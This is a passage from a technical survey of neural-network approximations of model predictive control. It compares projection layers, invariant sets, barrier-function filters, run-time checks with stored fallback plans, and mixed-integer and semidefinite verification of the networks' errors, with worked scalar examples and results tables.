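If the correction succeeds at every step, each next state is feasible by the shifted-plan argument, but only if the plans end in a suitable terminal set and the model is accurate.

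Without a terminal set, the correction can accept an input after which a constraint violation is unavoidable. In the scalar example with a horizon of one step, it accepts full braking at $x = 1.2$, after which no input can keep the state within 1.5 at the following step. The same problem could arise in the DiffSlack test, which has no terminal set and involves a car that, unlike the unicycle, can't stop instantly.

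Model error is a particular problem for projections, because the nearest permitted point usually lies on a boundary. At $x = 0.995$, a projection changes the input from $-0.98$ to $-0.99$, which takes the modelled system to exactly 1. If the real system is $x^+ = 2.01x + u$, it arrives at 1.00995 instead and escapes. Because a projection removes the network's errors but not the model's, it doesn't replace the margins of a tightened solver.

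### Keeping the next state in an invariant set

One can avoid the plan altogether and correct only the first input. This needs a control invariant set $C$: a set of states within the limits such that from each of them, some permitted input leads back into $C$. The layer moves the network's input to the nearest $u$ with

$$u \in \mathcal U \quad\text{and}\quad f(x,u) \in C .$$

If the system starts in $C$ and the model is exact, it stays there for ever, whatever the network does.

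In the scalar example, $C$ is the interval $|x| \le 1$, and the permitted inputs lie between $\max(-1, -1-2x)$ and $\min(1, 1-2x)$. The layer makes the earlier network, whose output stops at $\pm 0.99$, safe from every feasible start. At $x = 1$, the layer changes the control input from $-0.99$ to $-1$. The state then stays at 1 and never gets closer to the target, so the guarantee does not cover convergence.

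Wang, Margellos and Cannon cite two earlier architectures that project in this way to get recursive feasibility for linear MPC. The hard part is finding $C$. The textbook procedure starts from all states within the limits, removes those from which no permitted input leads back into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the scalar example, a limit $a$ becomes $(a+1)/2$ in each round:

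$$1.5,\quad 1.25,\quad 1.125,\quad 1.0625,\ \dots$$

The sequence approaches 1 but never reaches it, and none of the sets along the way is invariant. It is safer to start from an invariant set such as $|x| \le 0.5$ and repeatedly add the states that can reach it in one step, which gives bounds of 0.75, 0.875 and so on. We can stop at any point and still have an invariant set, though it will be smaller than the largest possible one.

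For linear dynamics, each round gives a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat faces. For general nonlinear dynamics, the next set usually has no formula, and grid-based numerical methods need a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Barrier functions describe the set by a function $b$ that is non-negative on $C$. As Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, explain, a system in continuous time with $\dot x = f_0(x) + f_1(x)u$ stays in $C$ if the input varies regularly enough with the state and always satisfies

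$$\nabla b(x)^\top f_0(x) + \nabla b(x)^\top f_1(x)\,u + \alpha(b(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. This condition is linear in $u$ even if the dynamics are nonlinear and $C$ is not convex, so a HardNet or ΠNet layer can enforce it.

For the cart that brakes at up to 2 m/s², let $s$ be the distance left before the required clearance and $v$ the speed. Let $b = s - v^2/4$, the distance that would remain after full braking. With $\alpha(b) = b$, a cart moving at 1 m/s must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more when $s$ is 0.5 m, and at the full 2 m/s² when $s$ is 0.25 m. The method needs a suitable $b$, which is as hard to find as $C$, and if there are several conditions, one input must satisfy them all. A digital controller holds its input between measurements, so it meets the condition only at the sampling instants unless the designer adds a margin.

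### Safe inputs in several pieces

On a nonlinear system, the safe inputs may not form a single convex set. For example, a vehicle in front of an obstacle can steer left or right but can't go straight. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles this case exactly for piecewise affine dynamics, which follow a different affine formula in each region of the state space. If the safe set is made of several polyhedra, the safe inputs at each state also form a collection of polyhedra. A second network predicts which polyhedron is nearest to the controller's output, and a projection moves the output into it. If the prediction is wrong, the projection changes the input more than necessary, but the input is still safe.

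The tests of ShardNet used a double integrator, a point that a controller pushes along a line, with position and velocity as its state. In one test, the network had to imitate a given control law without leaving a set made of two polyhedra. A network trained without safety constraints reproduced the law almost perfectly, with an error of 0.000008, but left the set. An existing method that retrains an unsafe network until it passes verification made it safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout training and had an error of 0.3.

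In another test, a neural network also represented the invariant set, and ShardNet selected among 5,325 to 13,251 pieces. None of 3,000 ten-step runs violated a constraint for two formally verified sets, but 0.667% of runs did for an unverified set.

The projection is exact, so the difficulty lies in obtaining a valid set. Verifying a learned set relies on integer optimisation and sampling, which scale poorly, and the examples have only two state variables. Repairing one counterexample can also create another elsewhere. The controller has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step, which limits its speed. If the set is unverified, the controller can reach a state for which the layer finds no safe input, and Chung and Kousik write that a backup controller is then needed.

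## Can a check at run time, with a fallback, keep the guarantee?

If a correction layer fails to find a feasible plan, the controller has nothing safe to apply. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) avoid this in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* by always keeping a feasible plan in memory. The network's plan replaces the stored one only if it passes a check.

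### The algorithm and its proof

The controller starts with a stored plan that meets every constraint from the initial state. At each step, it does the following:

1. Measure the state $x$ and run the network to get a whole plan $\hat{\mathbf u}$.
2. Simulate $\hat{\mathbf u}$ with the model and check every limit, including the terminal set.
3. If $\hat{\mathbf u}$ breaks a constraint, select the stored plan. Otherwise, select whichever of the two plans costs less from $x$.
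4. Apply the first input of the selected plan.
5. Drop that input, append the terminal controller's input at the end, and store the result for the next step.

The selected plan is always feasible, because it is either a network plan that passed the check or the stored plan, which was already feasible. By the shifted-plan argument, the plan stored for the next step is also feasible, and the same holds at every later step.

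For convergence, let $V_t$ be the cost of the plan selected at step $t$. Its shifted version costs at most $V_t - \ell(x_t,u_t)$, and the controller replaces that version only with a cheaper plan, so

$$V_{t+1} \le V_t - \ell(x_t,u_t), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \ell(x_t,u_t) \le V_0 .$$

The stage costs must shrink to zero, which takes the state to the target. The proof doesn't rely on the network's accuracy, so both results would hold even if the network returned random numbers. They depend on an exact model, a feasible first plan and a valid terminal set.

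In the scalar example, take the network whose output stops at $\pm 0.99$, a horizon of five steps and a start at 0.9901. Without a check, the system becomes infeasible at step 7. With the check, the network's first two plans pass. Its plan at step 2 would end at 1.0028, outside the terminal set, so the controller follows the stored plan instead. This takes the state to 0.9964, where the terminal controller $u = -x$ holds it. (The calculation leaves out the cost comparison, because the example has no valid terminal cost.)

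### How often the check rejects the network

Hose and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor, also used by Hertneck and colleagues, and on a simulated quadcopter that must not hit a wall. Both tests use a horizon of ten steps.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Solved problems in the training data | 0.9 million | 9.6 million |
| Network plans that are feasible at new random states | 99% | 72% |
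| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, network with check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time per step, network with check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time per step, solver | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

In one quadcopter run, the network's plans were feasible for the first 0.6 seconds, but the quadcopter later crashed into the wall. With the check, three steps of the stored plan were enough to avoid it.

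A high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean a network is unsafe. The reactor network's plans were nearly always feasible, and cost was a reason for 99.9% of the rejections. The stored plan is hard to improve on there because it is the remainder of a plan that was already good. For the quadcopter, a state limit was a reason for 72.5% of the rejections and cost for 40.6% (a plan can fail for more than one reason).

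Clement, Farsang and colleagues, in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, point out that near the target both plans cost almost nothing, so a negligible difference is enough for a rejection. They therefore accept a feasible plan that costs up to $\epsilon_t$ more than the stored one, where

$$\epsilon_t = \min\{0.01,\; 0.9\,\ell(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})\} .$$

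The cost of the selected plan then still falls by at least a tenth of the stage cost at each step, so the state converges. This tolerance raised the share of accepted plans from 35.7% to 98.3% for a vehicle among obstacles, and from 4.4% to 97.1% for a robot arm reaching into a shelf. A fixed tolerance can achieve similar acceptance rates, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

### How much faster is it?

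Based on the table, the checked network is about 5,200 times faster than the solver for the reactor and 7,500 times faster for the quadcopter. Much of this speedup is due to the solver being slow. Hose and colleagues explain that it needed many iterations, partly because of the terminal constraint and the lack of a good initial guess (a warm start). Clement and colleagues used the same quadcopter benchmark and solver software, acados, on a different computer. Their solver took 21.6 ms on average and their checked network took 0.36 ms, a speedup of 60. On their other three systems, the speedup was between 27 and 92.

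The checked network's running time also varies much less than the solver's. On the robot arm, the solver took 35 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 270 ms. The checked network took 0.383 ms, with a standard deviation of 0.012 ms.

### What happens if the network is poor

If the check rejects every plan, the controller follows its first plan to the end and then switches to the terminal controller. The system stays safe but performs only as well as that first plan. With the strict cost comparison, the total cost of the run provably never exceeds the cost of the first plan, whatever network is used. The tolerance that Clement and colleagues use weakens this limit about tenfold, although their measured costs stayed close to the solver's.

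They also ran the controller without the network, using only the stored plan. In one set of tests, the first plan came from the solver. In another, it came from a solver with a hundredfold penalty on the inputs, which makes the plan feasible but too timid. The table gives the average extra cost relative to running the solver at every step:

| System | Solver's first plan, no network | Solver's first plan, with network | Timid first plan, no network | Timid first plan, with network |
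|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

When the first plan is good, the network can improve little, and on the robot arm it makes the result slightly worse. This is unsurprising in a simulation without disturbances, because nothing happens that the first plan did not account for. The network's benefit is clearer with the conservative plans, where it removes most of the extra cost.

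When Clement and colleagues trained networks for the robot arm by imitation, none of the unchecked runs reached the target, probably because every training example started with the arm at rest. With the check and a feasible first plan, the theorem would still guarantee that the arm reaches the target.

### Where does the first plan come from?

Wang and colleagues object that the method needs a feasible plan to start with, and that finding one may require solving the original problem. There are several ways to get one:

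- **Solve the problem once.** A robot at rest can wait a second or two for its first plan, but a drone already in the air may not be able to. If the starting state is known in advance, the designer can solve the problem offline.
- **Start in a steady state.** Hose and colleagues note that a first plan is easy to construct there. Simply holding the input is enough only if that steady state lies in the terminal set. From any other steady state, the designer also needs a known route to the target.
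- **Use the network's first plan if it passes the check.** For random starting states, this works 99% of the time for the reactor and 72% for the quadcopter.
- **Repair the network's first plan.** The correction of Wang and colleagues made nearly all of the tank network's plans feasible. Their controller has no stored plan to use when a correction fails, so the two methods would complement each other well.

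Hose and colleagues also suggest applying the network's inputs unchecked until one of its plans passes the check. This may work in practice, but nothing guarantees that the system stays within its limits until then.

Clement and colleagues start every run from one solver plan and leave its computing time out of their results. Including it would reduce the average speedup for a 100-step quadcopter run from 60 times to about 37 times, which is still large.

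### Disturbances and long replays

A gust can push the system to a state from which the stored plan breaks a constraint, and if the network's plan also fails the check, the controller has no safe plan left. In the scalar example, any outward push at $x = 1$ does this.

Hose and colleagues train their networks on a solver with tightened limits to leave a margin for the network's errors. If every input in the network's plan is close enough to the tightened solver's, the plan always passes the feasibility check. A larger error at worst causes a rejection, whereas in the designs of Hertneck and colleagues and Alsmeier and colleagues it would invalidate the guarantee. However, the check uses the real limits, so an accepted plan may leave no room for a disturbance such as a gust. To cover disturbances, the check has to use tightened limits too. The argument for growing margins then applies to the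 stored plan, because it requires the plan to be feasible for the tightened problem but not optimal.

A long replay also delays the controller's response to disturbances. The controller adds each new input at the end of the stored plan, so if it rejects the network many times in a row, it applies inputs based on measurements from $N$ steps earlier. In the scalar example with a horizon of five, an outward push of 0.001 grows to 0.032 before any input responds to it.

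Both groups reduce this problem by adding a fixed feedback term to every planned input, so that even a replayed plan responds to the current state. Hose and colleagues also mention switching to the terminal controller once the state reaches the terminal set, after which every input depends on the latest measurement.

Keeping a fallback feasible despite disturbances and errors in the estimated state can require the online optimisation that the network was supposed to replace. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) presents a controller for robots whose perception may fail, which solves a robust problem online so that a route to a safe recovery set always exists. Clement and colleagues tested noisy measurements only on networks without the run-time check, so their results don't show how the stored plan performs under noise.

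Lee warns that two simpler fallbacks, holding the last command and clipping a new one, do not preserve feasibility in general. Stopping may be safe, but *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that robot tests should report both the collision rate and how often the fallback runs, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. A stored MPC plan at least continues towards the target.

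### Starting the solver from the network's plan

One can give the network's plan to the solver as a warm start instead of applying it directly. If the solver finishes in time, the usual MPC guarantees apply in full. But Lee points out that a good initial guess does not make an infeasible problem feasible. It also doesn't limit how long the solver may take.

A learned warm start is also useful only if it improves on reusing the previous plan, which takes no extra computation. In an MPC test in *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026), the solver needed a median of 13 iterations from a cold start and 3 from the previous solution, so a network could save at most three more. Comparisons with a cold start can therefore overstate a network's benefit. In *Warm-starting active-set solvers using graph neural networks* (2025), for example, the solver ran about five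 times faster from learned guesses than from a cold start on the largest problems.

*Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (2019) compares the network's guesses with "hot starts", which reuse the solver's earlier work. With the network's guesses, the solver found feasible plans of acceptable cost sooner but took longer to reach a tight optimality threshold. The guesses are therefore most useful if the solver may stop early. For nonlinear problems, Hose and colleagues cite an earlier study in which learned warm starts increased the average computing time.

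Even with a warm start, some solves can far exceed the time budget. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports 28,131 warm-started solves for a simulated car, with a budget of 100 ms per solve. The median solve took 28.4 ms, but 5% took 230 ms or more and the slowest took 5.74 seconds. In the 0.58% of cases where a solve failed or missed its tolerance, the car braked gently.

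A stored plan would also help here. The controller could stop the solver at the deadline, check its unfinished plan the same way as a network's, and use the stored plan if the check fails. This keeps the guarantee within a fixed time limit, but it is slower than using a network. In the tests by Hose and colleagues, a single solver iteration took 0.7 ms for the reactor and 2.4 ms for the quadcopter, roughly ten times as long as the network and the check together.

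### Filtering the input with a barrier function

A barrier-function filter checks only the next input. For a controller that acts in steps, a common condition on the barrier function $b$, which is non-negative on the safe set, is

$$b(x^+) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 .$$

If the control input proposed by the network meets this condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it, usually with the nearest input that meets the condition. Finding the nearest such input requires solving a small optimisation problem, which *ShieldNN* (2020) avoids by using a second network designed to return a safe input at every state in the safe set.

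In the scalar example, let $b = 1 - |x|$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the state may cover at most half the remaining distance to the edge in one step. At $x = 0.995$, the next state may be at most 0.9975, so the filter changes the network's input from $-0.99$ to $-0.9925$. The same happens at the next step, and the state approaches 1 without passing it. A stored plan from the solver would instead brake fully and bring the state down to 0.84 in five steps. As with projection onto an invariant set, the guarantee covers safety but not convergence or cost.

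The filter is fast if a formula for $b$ is available, because it doesn't have to simulate a whole plan. Without a formula, the values of $b$ can come from solving an MPC-like problem. A predictive barrier filter solves two problems at each step. The first finds the smallest violation of the state limits that the system can achieve from the current state, and the second finds the smallest change to the proposed input that is compatible with that violation. This works without a formula for the safe set, but it gives up much of the network's speed.

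*Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) replaces the first optimisation problem with a network that predicts its optimal value. The computing time no longer depends on the horizon, but the guarantee again depends on the network's accuracy. The system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the network's error.

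Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, extend the analysis to disturbances. They prove that small prediction errors and disturbances can leave the system only slightly outside the safe set in the long run. The result also covers starting states outside the safe set but within a larger region, so the filter can bring the system back after a disturbance pushes it past a state limit. Hose and colleagues' method has no guarantee from such a state, because no plan starting there can meet every constraint.

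## Can the worst case over all states be computed?

Tightened solvers and learned barrier functions both rely on a bound on the network's error that holds across a region. Random tests can't provide such a bound, and the coverage certificates of Alsmeier and colleagues need a dense grid of solved problems. For linear MPC, an optimisation program can more directly search the region for the state with the largest error and prove that no other state is worse. For nonlinear systems, similar searches can bound the suboptimality of a network's plan, though so far only for very small problems.

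### The largest error of a ReLU network

With linear dynamics, linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the MPC law is piecewise affine. A network of ReLU neurons, each of which computes $\max(0,p)$ from its input $p$, is also piecewise affine, because its output is an affine function of the state wherever the same neurons are on ($p>0$). The difference between the two laws is therefore piecewise affine, and on each piece the largest error occurs at a corner. But 60 neurons allow up to $2^{60}$ on-off patterns, which is too many to list.

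Mixed-integer optimisation, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, avoids the list. Take one neuron with output $z = \max(0,p)$, and suppose that $p$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$. Add a variable $\sigma$ that must be 0 or 1, and require

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge p, \qquad z \le h\sigma, \qquad z \le p - l(1-\sigma).$$

These conditions force $z = p$ when $\sigma = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $\sigma = 0$. They can be satisfied only with the correct choice of $\sigma$. For example, if $p = 2$, then $\sigma = 0$ would require $z$ to be at most 0 and at least 2.

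Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, search for the state that maximises the distance between the control inputs given by the network and by MPC. They encode every neuron with equivalent inequalities and treat the MPC law in a similar way. At the optimal plan, each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero, where the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal cost would fall if the constraint were loosened. A yes-or-no variable for each constraint indicates which case applies. Together with a linear equation for the optimum, these conditions determine the solver's plan exactly, so the search never has to call the solver.

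The standard method for such problems is branch and bound. It lets the yes-or-no variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear problem whose solution is an upper bound on the error. It then splits the problem into two cases, with one variable set to 0 or 1, computes a bound for each, and drops any case whose bound is below an error it has already found. It returns the exact maximum error and a state where it occurs. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data if the error is too large.

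The network in the scalar example, whose output stops at $\pm 0.99$, needs only two neurons:

$$\hat u = 0.99 - \max(0,\, 2x + 0.99) + \max(0,\, 2x - 0.99).$$

The network's largest error is 0.01. The same search can maximise the size of the next state. Over the feasible set $|x| \le 1$, the maximum is 1.01, at $|x| = 1$, so the search finds the failure that a test of 100 random starts misses 37% of the time. Over $|x| \le 0.99$, the maximum is 0.99, which proves that the network keeps every state that starts in that interval there forever. Fabiani and Goulart describe a similar, earlier method by Karg and Lucia, which solves one mixed-integer problem for each limit on the inputs and states.

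### From the largest error to stability

Fabiani and Goulart use the largest error $\bar e$ in a stability proof. Under the exact MPC law, the value function shrinks at each step by at least a factor $\gamma < 1$. An input error of at most $\bar e$ moves the next state by at most $s\bar e$, where $s$ depends on the dynamics. If $L_V$ is a Lipschitz constant of the value function, then

$$V_N(x^+) \le \gamma V_N(x) + L_V\, s\, \bar e .$$

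Let $c$ be the largest level for which the set $V_N(x) \le c$ lies within the state limits. The designer picks a slower rate $\rho$ between $\gamma$ and 1, and the network passes if

$$\bar e < \frac{(\rho - \gamma)\,c}{s\,L_V}.$$

If the system starts anywhere in that set, its state then stays within its limits and converges to a smaller set around the target. This smaller set can shrink as the error decreases.

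A fixed error bound isn't enough to prove that the state reaches the target, because even a tiny error may keep pushing it away. The error also has to shrink as the state approaches the target. Near the target, no constraint is active and the MPC law is linear. If the network is exact at the target and the Lipschitz constant of its error is small enough nearby, the state converges to the target. A second mixed-integer problem computes this constant exactly.

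The sufficient limit on the constant is conservative. Suppose the MPC law gives $x^+ = 0.5x$ and the network's error adds at most $L|x|$. The state converges for any $L$ below 0.5, but Fabiani and Goulart's formula requires $L$ below 0.35.

They tested both conditions on groups of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs, each limited to $\pm 1$. The horizon was five steps. The table compares the computing time with that of explicit MPC, which they stopped after an hour.

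| Configuration | Neurons | Time for explicit MPC | Largest error | Error allowed | Time to find the largest error | Condition near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 122 s | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 s | met |
| b | 42 | 810 s | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 s | met |
| c | 73 | over 1 hour | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 s | not met |
| d | 62 | over 1 hour | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 s | met |
| e | 62 | over 1 hour | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 s | met |
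| f | 63 | over 1 hour | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 s | not met |

All six networks pass the error condition, most of them by a factor of more than 70. In simulation, even the two that fail near the target have almost the same control cost as the solver, so a network can fail the condition and still perform well.

Passing it doesn't mean much here either, because springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. A network that always outputs zero is never more than 1 away from the solver's output, so it would pass the error condition in configurations a and b. An unstable system would be a much harder test. In the scalar example, the proof can't cover the whole feasible set, because at $x = 1$ the exact law leaves the state unchanged and the value function can't decrease.

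The certificate compares the largest error, which the search computes exactly, with an allowed error that depends on $c$ and $L_V$. Fabiani and Goulart estimated both numerically, so the certificate is also less exact than the search.

### The sizes of problem solved so far

The computing time depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of states. Configuration b differs from configuration a mainly in having one more input, and its search took 17 times as long. Networks with 41 to 73 neurons are also small compared with the tank network, which has 200 neurons in its hidden layer, and the reactor network of Alsmeier and colleagues, which has 96 across its three hidden layers.

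Searching only for the steepest slope of the MPC law is faster. Fabiani and Goulart computed it for seven examples from the literature with two or three state variables, taking between 0.14 and 16 seconds for each. Their result is a true maximum, whereas Alsmeier and colleagues had to use the largest of 10,000 sampled slopes for their nonlinear reactor.

*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) extends the exact computation to other piecewise affine control laws designed for linear systems with uncertain dynamics. Exact computation is still limited to small, linear problems. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which studies networks that set the output of power plants, reports that engineers typically use exact methods only on trained networks of moderate size with linear constraints. Large networks need too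 many yes-or-no variables, and nonlinear physics often makes the problem intractable.

### Semidefinite programs

A faster but inexact approach uses quadratic constraints that hold whether a neuron is on or off, so it doesn't have to decide which state each neuron is in. For $z = \max(0,p)$, the constraints are $z \ge 0$, $z \ge p$ and $z(z-p) = 0$.

Suppose that a controlled system follows $x^+ = 0.9x - 0.5z$ with $z = \max(0,x)$. Since $xz = z^2$,

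$$(x^+)^2 - x^2 = -0.19x^2 - 0.9xz + 0.25z^2 = -0.19x^2 - 0.65z^2 .$$

This is negative for every $x \ne 0$, so $x^2$ falls at each step and the system settles at zero. The proof doesn't depend on whether the neuron is on.

For a larger network, a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation problem over matrices) searches for a combination of such facts that proves the result, without checking the exponentially many on-off patterns. If it finds no proof, the network may still be stable, because the quadratic facts describe the neurons only partly. Sum-of-squares methods, such as the one in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), extend this approach to higher-degree polynomials, which can prove more but lead to larger optimisation problems.

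*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a survey, lists several methods that use semidefinite programs to compute a certified upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. These methods could also help with coverage certificates. Alsmeier and colleagues bounded the constant by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, which usually gives a loose bound. A tighter upper bound would let them space the training points further apart.

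### From the cost gap to stability

For nonlinear MPC, the control law is generally not piecewise affine, so the exact encoding no longer works. Wang and colleagues compare costs instead of inputs, so a plan that differs from the solver's but has the same cost counts as equally good.

Let $d$ be the distance from the target, $\|x - x_{\text{ref}}\|$. Their theorem concerns a set $\Omega$ of states with $V_N(x) \le c$ and makes these assumptions about every state in it:

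- The stage cost is at least $q d^2$.
- The value function lies between $a d^2$ and $b d^2$.
- The controller's plan is feasible, and it costs at most $\eta d^2 + \beta$ more than the optimal plan, with $\eta < q$.

The proof starts from the shifted-plan inequality, by which the value function falls by at least the stage cost minus the plan's suboptimality. Inserting the assumptions gives

$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) - (q-\eta)\,d^2 + \beta \le \rho V_N(x) + \beta, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{q-\eta}{b}.$$

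If $\rho c + \beta \le c$, the next state is in $\Omega$ again, so the argument can continue for ever. After $k$ steps, the value function is at most $\rho^k V_N(x_0) + \beta/(1-\rho)$. The first term vanishes with time, and the lower bound $a d^2 \le V_N$ turns the rest into a distance:

$$d \le \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{a(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{b\,\beta}{a\,(q-\eta)}} \quad \text{in the limit.}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the state reaches the target. Otherwise it ends up in a neighbourhood whose radius grows with the square root of $\beta$.

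For the tanks, $q = a = 1$, and $b = 7$ is large enough near the target. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the water levels end up within 0.37 cm of the target, and the decaying term halves about every 13 seconds. With $\eta = 0.9$ and the same $\beta$, the levels end up within 0.84 cm, and the term halves every 67 seconds. But a larger $\eta$ also permits a larger gap away from the target, so a smaller $\beta$ may be enough.

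The proof requires the cost condition to hold at every state the system visits. If it fails at one, the value function may rise by more than the proof allows and the state may leave $\Omega$, even when the average gap is low. All runs pass through the small area around the target, and many stay there for hours, so a failure there can affect every run even if it is rare among random starting states.

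### A search that finds the optimal plan by itself

Checking the condition seems to require the globally optimal cost at every state. One can avoid this by letting the search choose a competing plan $\mathbf u$ along with the state:

$$J_N(x,\hat{\mathbf u}) - V_N(x) = \max_{\mathbf u \text{ feasible}} \big[J_N(x,\hat{\mathbf u}) - J_N(x,\mathbf u)\big].$$

The competing plan only has to be feasible. The difference is largest when that plan's objective value is lowest, so the maximisation finds the optimal plan.

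*Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (Sambharya, Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses this argument to compute the exact worst-case gap for solvers rather than networks. Many solvers guarantee only a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, which may be far from the best plan. For a nonlinear system with two states, one limited input and horizons of 15 to 35 steps, the worst gap over a square of starting states was below $10^{-6}$. Every such point from these states is therefore globally optimal to within that tolerance, so one solver run gives a reliable reference for scoring a network. For a two-state chemical reactor with horizons of up to five steps, the result did not establish this.

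Sambharya and colleagues also check stability by searching for a state from which the cost of the plan fails to fall. A pendulum under a controller that linearises the dynamics passed this check with horizons of three, four and five steps, but not six, so a longer horizon doesn't always make stability easier to prove. Sambharya and colleagues name computing time as the main limitation, and all their examples have two state variables.

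They write that verification methods for neural controllers can't measure suboptimality because a network doesn't solve an optimisation problem. This is true of a network that returns only the first control input, but a whole plan has a cost, and Wang and colleagues apply the same argument to it.

### Branch and bound on the coupled tanks

With nonlinear dynamics, the search over states and competing plans is nonconvex. Wang and colleagues use two approximations to replace it with convex problems that can only overestimate the gap.

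The first loosens the dynamics. In the tank model, the outflow depends on the square root of the water level. Between any two points on the square-root curve, the curve lies above the straight line joining them, and the relaxed model lets the square root take any value between the line and the curve. Competing plans can therefore reach a lower objective value than any real plan, which makes the computed gap larger than the true one. The error in the first tank's outflow can reach 0.61 cm per step when the level ranges from 0.1 to 30 cm, but it is at most 0.001 cm when the level ranges from 16 to 18 cm. So the method repeatedly splits the range of states and inputs at one step of the plan, solves a convex problem for each part, and drops the parts where the gap is already small enough.

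The other approximation is of the cost of the network's plan after correction, which has no simple formula. Wang and colleagues draw 165 random starting states from a region and fit a plane that lies above the cost at all of them. If the resulting bound on the gap is too large, they split the region into four and repeat this in each part.

They ran 200 rounds of this, with up to 50 splits of the dynamics in each, for values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The bound on $\beta/(q-\eta)$, which determines the size of the final neighbourhood, fell as the rounds went on and was much smaller for large $\eta$. For $\eta = 0.7$, the bound on $\beta$ was zero over much of the region. The positive values were near the target, where the permitted gap $\eta d^2$ shrinks to nothing and any slack in the approximations counts. (The gap at the target itself is zero, because Wang and colleagues add a term to the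 network's output that makes it exact there.)

### What 165 samples can prove

The plane lies above the cost at the sampled states, but it may lie below it elsewhere. For two state variables, the plane has three free coefficients, and scenario optimisation, the theory of optimising against random samples, gives the condition

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{K}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{K-i} \le \delta .$$

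For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the smallest sufficient number of samples is $K = 165$. With 99% confidence, the computed gap bound then holds for at least 95% of the states in the region.

The theorem needs the bound to hold at all states, and Wang and colleagues say that the probabilistic guarantee does not by itself establish the closed-loop properties. The remaining 5% of states matter because a run visits many states. If the visited states were like independent draws, a run would have a better than even chance of meeting an exception within 14 steps, or 20 seconds. An exception may be harmless, but the samples do not limit how far the cost exceeds the plane there.

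The 99% confidence applies to each region separately. With a 1% chance of error in each of 200 regions, two errors are expected, so there is no joint guarantee. Just 289 samples per region would give 99% confidence in all 200 together. Lowering the 5% to 0.1% would take many more, about 8,400 per region, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

The theorem also assumes that every corrected plan is feasible, but the correction failed at five of the 6,372 states in the data. The tank result is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the controller settles close to the target.

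### A bound at the current state

For convex problems, a controller can bound how suboptimal its current plan is while it runs, without a solver. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2019) trains two networks for this. The primal network returns a plan, and the dual network returns a multiplier for each constraint.

A one-step problem shows how the multipliers help. Let $x^+ = x + u$ start at 1, with cost $(1+u)^2 + u^2$ and the limit $u \ge -0.3$. The best input is $-0.3$, at a cost of 0.58. For any multiplier $\mu \ge 0$, define

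$$D(\mu) = \min_u \big[(1+u)^2 + u^2 + \mu(-0.3-u)\big] = 0.5 + 0.2\mu - \tfrac18\mu^2 .$$

For a permitted input, the added term is zero or negative, so $D(\mu)$ cannot exceed the optimal cost. Suppose the primal network returns $u = -0.28$, at a cost of 0.597, and the dual network returns $\mu = 0.7$. Then $D(0.7) = 0.579$, so the cost of this input is at most 0.018 above the optimal cost, and the true gap is 0.017.

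The bound holds for any non-negative multiplier, so a poor dual network makes it looser (with $\mu = 0$ it would be 0.097) but not invalid. If the plan meets every constraint and the gap is below a chosen limit, the controller applies its first input. Otherwise, a backup takes over, such as a simple, cautious controller or the solver itself. On a simulated vehicle-control problem, the method ran up to 62 times faster than online optimisation on a laptop.

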